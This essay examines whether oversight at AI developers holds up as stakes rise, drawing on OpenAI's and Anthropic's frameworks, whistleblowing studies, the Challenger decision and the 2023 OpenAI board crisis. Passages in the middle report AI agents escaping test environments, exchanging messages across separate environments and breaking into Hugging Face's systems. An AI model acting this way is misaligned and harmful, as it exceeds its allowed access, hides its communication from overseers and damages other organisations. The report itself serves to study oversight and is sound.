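# Whether Internal Checks at AI Developers Strengthen as the Stakes Rise

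## Who can stop a decision at an AI developer, and what the stakes are

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most advanced AI models, largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train, use or sell. Each company's internal checks are the people and bodies inside it that can question, delay or stop such a decision, including the board of directors, safety teams, ordinary employees and whistleblowers. Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from cases where little was at stake, and it is not clear that the same people would act the same way if a mistake could kill thousands.

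A developer that publishes a safety report a few weeks late saves some staff time and probably harms nobody. OpenAI has a lapse of roughly that size on its record. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, the company promised to review the document, and potentially update it, at least once a year. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old and took no account of the company's restructuring in between, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of that restructuring, pointed out. (A review that changed nothing would technically have kept the promise.)

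Halting a training run costs far more. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Does a company's record of keeping or breaking low-stakes commitments help predict how it will handle a decision like this one?

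### Safety stakes and commercial stakes

"High stakes" can refer to safety stakes or commercial stakes. Safety stakes are the harm a wrong decision could do to people outside the company. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Commercial stakes are the money, market position and investor support the company loses by choosing caution. Even a partial safeguard can be expensive, as OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

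The safety and commercial stakes are both low when a document is overdue and both high when a training run is halted. The difficulty is that a model with dangerous abilities is often the company's most capable one, and so the one it most wants to sell. Anthropic's planned stock market listing adds to the commercial stakes. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), new pressure to deliver profits will test the company's commitment to put humanity's benefit first.

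A decision's safety stakes and financial stakes can differ. Protecting an unreleased model against theft might prevent a great deal of harm at modest cost, while withdrawing a popular chatbot with a minor flaw might cost a great deal and protect few people. A stakes-dependent check acts more often or more forcefully as the safety stakes rise. Whether it makes a company safer depends on which kind of stakes rises faster. A director who would overlook a late report has a much stronger reason to object to a dangerous model, but may also face much stronger resistance from executives and investors.

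### Measuring an intervention

Three measures help to compare cases: whether a check acted, how forcefully it acted, and whether the decision changed. The scale of force runs from a question to a written objection, a resignation, a public disclosure and finally the removal of an executive. A body with formal authority can also order a delay or halt, which is stronger than a written objection because the company has to obey it.

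These measures often conflict. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Requests for more information are the mildest step on the scale, but he said they had delayed models many other times. In November 2023, OpenAI's board took the strongest step and removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days.

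Sometimes people look at a problem and decide against acting. In June 2026 OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a running test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain recounts both this episode and Kolter's testimony, and notes that outsiders know little about when and why the committee used its powers. Without knowing which models the committee delayed, they cannot tell whether it saved its formal requests for the dangerous ones. Judging whether a decision changed also requires some idea of what the company would have done otherwise, and a model that ships a month late may still have the same flaws.

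### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and pause triggers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A pause trigger is a condition under which the developer has said it will halt training, testing or release. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical, the more dangerous level, also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. Critical is therefore a pause trigger for training, while High can only delay a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published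 on September 1, 2026, named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, sets a threshold for automated research. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs, or seems about to run, at double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company has committed to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model past the threshold, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their protections. Otherwise it promises only to "strongly consider pausing",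 reasoning that if one developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic can still stop when no trigger applies. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

OpenAI's policy also allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival.

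Somebody also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because test scores do not settle it. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" informed by tests. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met its automated research threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Even so, whoever decides whether a threshold has been met has much of the power over a pause before anyone debates whether to have one.

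### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, staff compile test results into one report and the planned protections into another. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group, which can only advise, may recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. Company leadership picks the group's members and chair, and can decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

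The Safety and Security Committee is outside that chain. Under the 2025 framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee's authority became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that may weigh a public mission against profit) controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and hold an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Delaware's attorney general secured a similar term, under which the committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

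The committee can stop a release, but its power over a training run is less clear. Although its oversight extends to "model development", Delaware's attorney general spelled out only a power to halt releases. OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that would settle the matter.

The foundation's board can intervene as a last resort, since it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But the two boards have almost the same members. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, with the right to observe the company's meetings, and the agreements called for a second director who sits only on that board within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had yet to name one by September 2026. It also found no public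 evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee, whose members all serve part-time. This may matter more than the wording of the committee's powers, because the committee can block only what it hears about. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether, before the Hugging Face attack, it had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments.

### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the scaling policy, approve a periodic Risk Report and decide what it means for training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterward. Their approval is required beforehand only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers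 other companies' models already pose. Anthropic expects to need that argument when it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high. On paper, this check strengthens as the stakes rise, because the board and the Trust gain a veto, but management writes the report that shows whether the condition applies.

The Trust has more influence through appointments. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and by October 2026 it could elect four of seven. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The extent of that power is hard to check because the trust agreement is not public, as the pseudonymous forum writer loops notes in *Anthropic's corporate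 structure* (2026). The same post notes that one of the four board seats the Trust fills was vacant in October. That left three directors from the Trust and three from shareholders. If they had split along those lines over a dangerous model, the chief executive, Amodei, would have broken the tie.

After Anthropic's listing, seven founders, including Amodei, will hold 50.1% of shareholder votes, according to Wise's report on the prospectus in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). Those votes let the founders elect three directors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The board's nominating committee can also refuse the Trust's choice for one designated seat of the Trust's four and send the matter to an employee vote. If the committee used that power, the Trust would need employees' support to keep its majority.

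### Other developers, and employees everywhere

In the versions of their frameworks published in 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI leave the decision to management. Google DeepMind refers its plans for models nearing a dangerous threshold to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. At Meta, a leadership team decides whether to approve a release, and xAI planned to make specific employees responsible for specific risks. None of these arrangements closely resembles OpenAI's nonprofit committee or Anthropic's Trust.

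Employees below these bodies generally cannot stop a decision, but they have access to some information and a way to complain. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of broken commitments and promises to protect the people who make them. It also promises to notify the board promptly when it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has guaranteed the full text to at least 200 employees and given the rest a lightly redacted version, partly because some facts relevant to the risk are now too sensitive to circulate widely. As a result, fewer of the employees who might object to a decision may see the most dangerous facts.

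### Two expectations about grave decisions

The hopeful hypothesis is that people scrutinize decisions more closely when the stakes are higher. On this view, people let a late report pass because little depends on it, but the same people would act differently if a model were dangerous. Directors would demand more evidence, employees would accept more risk to their careers, and executives would think harder about being blamed if things went wrong. OpenAI based its framework on a similar idea, setting a high bar for "severe harm" so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If the hypothesis holds, a series of minor lapses is a poor guide to how a developer would act when its conditions for a pause are met.

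Internal checks may instead fail to strengthen as the stakes rise, for either of two reasons. The first is that the pressure to go ahead may grow as fast as the danger. Anthropic concedes that safety work can require sacrifices and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The second is that nobody may recognize the danger in time, even if everyone acts in good faith. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in separate test environments were leaving each other messages, but did not grasp what it meant. In either case, people could fail to use an internal check before a catastrophe, just as they do when a report is late. The low-stakes record would then accurately predict how well checks work when a pause trigger is reached, or even overestimate it.

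## Severity, reporting and retaliation in other workplaces

Since the early 1980s, researchers have asked federal employees, soldiers, accountants and many others what they did when they saw wrongdoing at work. Some of these studies also recorded how serious the wrongdoing was, so they are a useful test of the hopeful hypothesis outside AI. Researchers usually define whistleblowing broadly, as telling someone who can act, usually a manager, about illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices in one's own organization. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) notes that most whistleblowers report internally, and that the few who go to outside authorities have generally reported internally first. The research therefore covers much of what an employee at an AI developer could do, from complaining to a supervisor to disclosing wrongdoing publicly.

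### Do people report graver wrongdoing more often?

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), the best-known meta-analysis of the evidence, combined 193 correlations (measures of how closely two things go together) from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Some samples recorded whether people had actually reported wrongdoing, and others whether they said they would. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly correlated with intending to report than with actually reporting. Studies that ask people to imagine serious wrongdoing are therefore likely to exaggerate how much severity affects reporting in real cases.

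Most of the evidence on severity is limited because it measures people's intentions to report wrongdoing rather than whether they reported it. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people intend to blow the whistle. More than half gave people an invented scenario, and only 30 asked about past events. Fourteen of the studies looked at severity, and Nicholls and colleagues report that all 14 found a stronger intention to report more serious wrongdoing. Such agreement is rare in this field (the same review found five studies in which women were more willing to report and seven in which men were). But it shows only the direction of the effect, which could still be small.

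Evidence about real reports is more limited, but it also suggests that reporting rises with severity. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) analyzed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. People who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and if they had convincing evidence. *Prediction of Whistleblowing or Non-reporting Observation* (Cassematis and Wortley, 2013) compared whistleblowers in the Australian public sector with people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. The strongest influences were how serious people thought the wrongdoing was and whether they felt it had harmed them personally. The claim that reporting rises with severity still relies heavily on these two studies, and *The role of personality in whistleblowing*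 (Fischer et al., 2024) cites the same two in support of it.

Both studies relied on people's own view of what they had seen. People have a reason to remember wrongdoing as serious if they took the risk of reporting it, and as minor if they stayed silent. This may explain some of the link between severity and reporting.

The type of wrongdoing also affects whether people report it, and this evidence is less encouraging for AI. Near, Rehg and colleagues (2004) surveyed employees of a large military base for *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* Those who had seen mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified breaches of the law were significantly more likely to report it than those who had seen theft, waste, discrimination or safety problems. This suggests that people don't treat safety as a special reason to speak up. It doesn't show that they ignore grave dangers,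 because a safety problem on a military base could be anything from a loose handrail to a faulty aircraft.

Somers and Casal (2011), in *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, found a similar effect in a narrower study of management accountants that concentrated on financial fraud. The type of wrongdoing affected both how serious the accountants thought it was and how likely they were to report it.

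### What people say they would do, and what they do

The clearest comparison of intention and action comes from *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021), a survey of 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. The survey asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Almost one in five had, and they were then asked whether they had reported it. Those who had not suspected a crime imagined a similar case at their workplace and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

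To compare the groups, Oelrich scored people who had reported a real crime as 5 and those who had stayed silent as 1. The 233 people who had faced a real decision averaged 2.70, so about 42% of them had reported. The 935 who only imagined one averaged 3.35, between "undecided" and "rather likely". The scales don't match perfectly, because people can be undecided about an imaginary crime but must either report a real one or not. When Oelrich counted only those in the second group who had chosen 1 or 5, the gap between the groups grew.

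Fear of retaliation explains part of the difference. Oelrich measured it on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people with a real case, each extra point of fear went with a drop of 0.32 in the reporting score, or roughly eight percentage points in the chance of reporting. Among people imagining a case, the drop was only 0.08, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in one alternative analysis. People seem to underestimate how much fear would keep them from reporting.

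Oelrich asked only about "significant" crimes, to exclude petty theft, so more than half of the people who suspected a serious crime at work said nothing. Other surveys found higher reporting rates. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) cites a 2018 business ethics survey in which nearly 30% of employees who had observed misconduct failed to report it, so about 70% did. The rate probably depends on what counts as misconduct and as a report. Even at 70%, a company couldn't assume that a particular person who saw a serious problem would raise it.

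Formal measures seem to encourage reporting. Employees were more likely to report real crimes at companies with measures such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct or training, but these measures did not make them less afraid. Senior employees were not significantly more likely to report than junior ones. Anthropic's channel for anonymous complaints might therefore bring in more reports even if employees still expect trouble for making them. The results also give a reason to discount promises such as an AI researcher's statement that they would refuse to help release a dangerous model, since that researcher is in the same position as Oelrich's second group.

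### Loyalty and rank

People also consider whom a report would hurt. Bergemann and Aven theorized that members of a close-knit group are less willing to report one of their own, out of loyalty and concern for the group's reputation, but more willing to report an outsider, because they expect their colleagues to stand by them if anyone retaliates. They tested this using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees in 24 departments and agencies, which covered both what people had done and what they thought they would do. They also ran an experiment with invented cases on a separate group. Both the survey and the experiment supported the theory.

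A close-knit safety team at an AI developer might be willing to challenge executives who want to release a model too early, but slower to report that one of its own members had made a serious mistake in the tests that cleared the model. The testing mistake is probably harder for a board to discover, because the board would depend on the same team for information about it.

A difference in rank can also discourage reporting. Batolas and colleagues combined 22 experiments, with 4,316 participants, on whether people would report someone close to them. The intention to report was 0.34 standard deviations higher when the wrongdoer was at the same level of the hierarchy than when there was a gap in rank. Personal closeness to the wrongdoer lowered the intention by 0.46 standard deviations. If one randomly chosen person considered reporting a friend and another considered reporting a more distant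 colleague, the second would be more willing about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if friendship made no difference.

Batolas and colleagues began this work because the 2005 meta-analysis had found the opposite, that people were more willing to report someone close to them. They explained the discrepancy by separating friendship from rank. Chief executives make or approve the most serious decisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so nearly everyone who might object to such a decision would be objecting to a superior.

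Concern for other people, however, may motivate reporting. According to Chicago Booth Review, researchers found that it was the strongest predictor of whistleblowing, both among people who had done it and among those who expected that they might. A danger to thousands of strangers ought to appeal to that concern. The researchers also found that people who cared more about loyalty were less likely to report.

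### How often employers retaliate

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals, has surveyed them about whistleblowing since 1980. In its 1984 report, *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government*, 55% of the employees who had reported wrongdoing and been identified said that nothing had happened to them, and about 11% said they had received credit. In a later board survey with more than 13,000 respondents, a larger share said they had suffered reprisals.

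The board's 2010 survey, which Bergemann and Aven also used, had similar results. About a third of the people who thought they had been identified as the source said they had experienced threats or reprisals, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011). The Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* reports that perceived reprisals for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. Those percentages are much lower, but they don't contradict the earlier figure, which covers only people who thought they had been identified.

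Dismissal is less common than milder punishment. *Personality and Whistleblowing* (Fischer, 2023) collects several estimates. About 8% of 1,000 whistleblowers who called a confidential advice line had lost their jobs, but callers have probably had more trouble than most, so the share may be lower among whistleblowers in general. About 8% of some 250 Norwegian whistleblowers reported retaliation by management. In another study, more than 10% of whistleblowers had received poor appraisals, and similar shares described closer monitoring, intimidation or being shunned by colleagues. These are employees' own accounts, and a supervisor might describe the same bad appraisal as deserved.

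If retaliation gets worse as wrongdoing gets more serious, the risk of reporting rises along with the reason to report, and the two could cancel out. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that the whistleblower's circumstances were probably the best predictor of retaliation. Somers and Casal found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and the retaliation that the accountants in their study had experienced, though they noted that earlier research had found one. A sample of accountants dealing with fraud may not include enough variety of wrongdoing to show whether the relationship exists. Nobody in these studies was reporting a danger on the scale that AI developers' safety frameworks describe.

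Even less is known about whether reports change anything. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) found only 34 suitable studies of the period after a report, of which 31 looked only at the whistleblower's side and 20 used only American participants. There is therefore some evidence on whether people act, a little on how forcefully they act, and almost none on whether the organization then makes a different decision, a question for which individual cases are more useful.

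### The objection to the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop a launch planned for the next morning. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. The night would be unusually cold for Florida, and the engineers feared the rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. In the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas had got past some of the seals. If a joint failed completely, the crew would probably die.

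The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, reconstructed the evening in its 1986 report. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol formally recommended against launching below 53°F. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

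The NASA officials also had a reasonable technical argument. Gas had leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F too, so the record did not show a simple effect of temperature. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who knew the seals best, could not quantify the danger and could say only that conditions were moving in the wrong direction.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay.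 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

By the measures used for AI companies, this check acted forcefully. The engineers persuaded their employer to formally advise its most important customer not to launch. Few of the whistleblowers in the surveys got that far. But the company withdrew its recommendation that same evening.

The commission's findings suggest several reasons. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when a contractor normally had to prove that it was safe. They had too little data from cold launches to do so. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against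 launching, or that its engineers still disagreed. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers and the managers responded differently to the same high stakes. NASA and Thiokol had accepted damage to the seals on earlier flights, and the engineers had gone along with those launches while warning about the joint. On the night they thought the danger was much greater, they argued hard against launching. Most of the managers treated the cold launch as another acceptable risk, so their record on earlier flights was a better guide to the outcome than the engineers' resistance.

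Nobody on the call raised the dispute with anyone above Marshall that night. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified to the commission, Thiokol reduced their duties. It restored McDonald's position only after members of Congress protested.

### Warnings about harm that has not happened

Challenger is a better comparison for AI than most whistleblowing research. An employee who reports fraud is usually describing something that has already happened and that everyone agrees is wrong, while one who warns about an AI model may be predicting harm that never comes, from a decision that breaks no law or company rule. An employee at OpenAI, for instance, could think leadership had accepted far too much risk without being able to point to any misconduct. The lack of a clear violation makes it harder to decide to speak up, apart from the question of whether the law would protect that employee.

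Several conditions that encourage reporting are weaker in AI. Miceli and Near found that convincing evidence mattered, and there is seldom much evidence for a prediction about a new model. Like Boisjoly, an AI safety researcher may have only a few worrying results and a sense of what they could lead to. Cassematis and Wortley found that people often reported wrongdoing that had harmed them personally, but the victims of a future AI disaster are mostly strangers who don't know they are at risk. Nicholls and colleagues also found that people were more willing to report wrongdoing that happened often. A catastrophe that has never happened doesn't meet that condition, although the smaller incidents that precede it can.

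Severity is harder to judge for an AI model than it was in the surveys, where people rated something they had seen. A model's seriousness depends on how large the possible harm is and how likely it is, and colleagues can agree about the size while disagreeing widely about the likelihood. An employee who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten faces a much graver decision than a colleague who puts it at one in a million. Fischer argues that personality affects whether someone judges a wrong serious enough to report. If so, a safety team could split over a dangerous model even if every member would speak up about a danger they were sure of.

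Some of the differences may encourage people to speak. Some people join safety teams because they worry about catastrophe, and the finding about concern for others suggests that they would be more willing than most to object. Raising such concerns is also part of their job, so a warning need not look like an accusation against a colleague. Experienced AI researchers can probably also find new work more easily than most federal employees, so they have less to fear from losing a job. The expectation of retaliation could still discourage them. If OpenAI's staff understood the company's dismissals in 2026 as punishment for speaking up, the dismissals could keep others quiet whatever the real reasons for them.

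Being able to leave easily also makes it easier to give up on changing a decision from inside. Casal and Bogui, in *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, surveyed 330 management accountants about what they would do if they knew of wrongdoing. The more serious the wrongdoing was, and the more retaliation they expected, the more they intended to leave. They were more inclined to stay and report it if they thought reporting would work. The survey again measured intentions, with the problems that Oelrich describes. But the results suggest that a grave danger at an AI company could drive out the employees most worried about it, especially if they had already seen executives overrule a warning. Resigning can be a forceful protest, but it also leaves the company with one fewer person who would object to the next decision.

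## OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, November 2023

Unlike the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch, who could only advise, OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the person in charge. They used it on Friday, November 17, 2023, when four of the six board members of the nonprofit that controlled the company removed the other two. Sam Altman lost both his board seat and his job as chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president and chairman, lost his board seat.

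The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, as the company noted when it announced the removal (OpenAI, 2023). They had the power to replace the chief executive and no direct financial reason not to use it.

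### Five days

The board's only stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos*. The board had announced that Brockman would stay on as an executive, but he quit that evening. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers also left, including Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the potential risks of AI.

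On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, said in a 2025 deposition that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

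Altman came back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday, but the board refused to reinstate him. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs in a new research unit to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. Investors looked into suing. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner refused the employees' demands and were prepared to test whether they would leave.

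On Tuesday night, the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, with a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the employees had suggested in their letter. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman did not regain his own board seat until March 2024.

### What the directors were reacting to

Early reports pointed to a dispute about safety. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed over how fast to commercialize AI and how to limit the harm to the public, according to Fortune (2023). Others guessed that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board.

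Toner rejected the theory about a breakthrough in her first long interview on the subject. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. By her account, Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident, and it took the board years to conclude that it could not believe him.

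Some of the incidents concerned safety reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he did not benefit from it. These details come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

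In the spring of 2026, Murati testified in Musk v. Altman, the trial over Elon Musk's accusation that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

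Fortune (2026) reported that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause", only a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and put it into a 52-page document.

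The board acted because of an accumulation of smaller matters. Nobody has said that the board was trying to stop a particular dangerous model. The additions to GPT-4 and the test in India probably put few people at risk, and the investment fund put nobody at risk. The safety stakes were closer to those of a late report than to those of a decision that could kill thousands.

The directors cared about small matters because they expected the stakes to rise. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the safety stakes "were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. Sutskever had said he did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button". The New Yorker writers Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated the episode, quoted that remark in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* and said they had found no single conclusive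 piece of evidence. In effect, the directors used Altman's low-stakes record to predict how he would behave when a mistake could be catastrophic, and they acted on that prediction instead of waiting to see if it was right.

There is a good argument for removing a chief executive who has misreported a safety approval. A part-time board knows mostly what the chief executive tells it, so it cannot count on learning about a dangerous model from such a person. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom they paid to testify, said that if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe.

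The timing had less to do with danger. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. It became feasible after several directors left and most of the rest were not obviously friendly to Altman. Then, in October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. According to Toner, Altman responded by lying to other directors to try to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate and at one point supported her removal. If a majority had supported removing Altman a year earlier, the board might well have acted sooner.

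### How good the evidence was

"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He blamed some of the conflict on misunderstandings.

The accounts against Altman are less independent than their close agreement suggests, though several people gave theirs under oath. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his document came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, because it had not occurred to him, and he knew of no other director who had. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He had thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed that review, but later realized he had only heard about it secondhand. He said the affair taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

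The trial also did not settle whether the directors had been right to distrust their chief executive. The court did not have to decide that question, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn toward profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings that was only a few paragraphs long.

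WilmerHale concluded that the old board had accurately explained its reasons. It found that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The firm also criticized them for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had not expected to destabilize the company.

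The finding on safety fits Lightcap's memo but seems to conflict with the testimony about misreported safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors objected to the misreporting but did not think the products were dangerous. Still, anyone who read only the memo or the summary would have concluded that safety had nothing to do with the crisis, which is too strong.

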